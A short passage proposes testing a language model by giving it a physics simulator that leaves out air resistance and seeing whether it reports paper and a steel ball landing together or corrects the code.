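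Another test would be to give a language model a simulator that leaves out air resistance, so that a sheet of paper lands at the same moment as a steel ball. Someone who understands falling objects would suspect the omission. The experimenter could see whether the model reports a tie or corrects the code.
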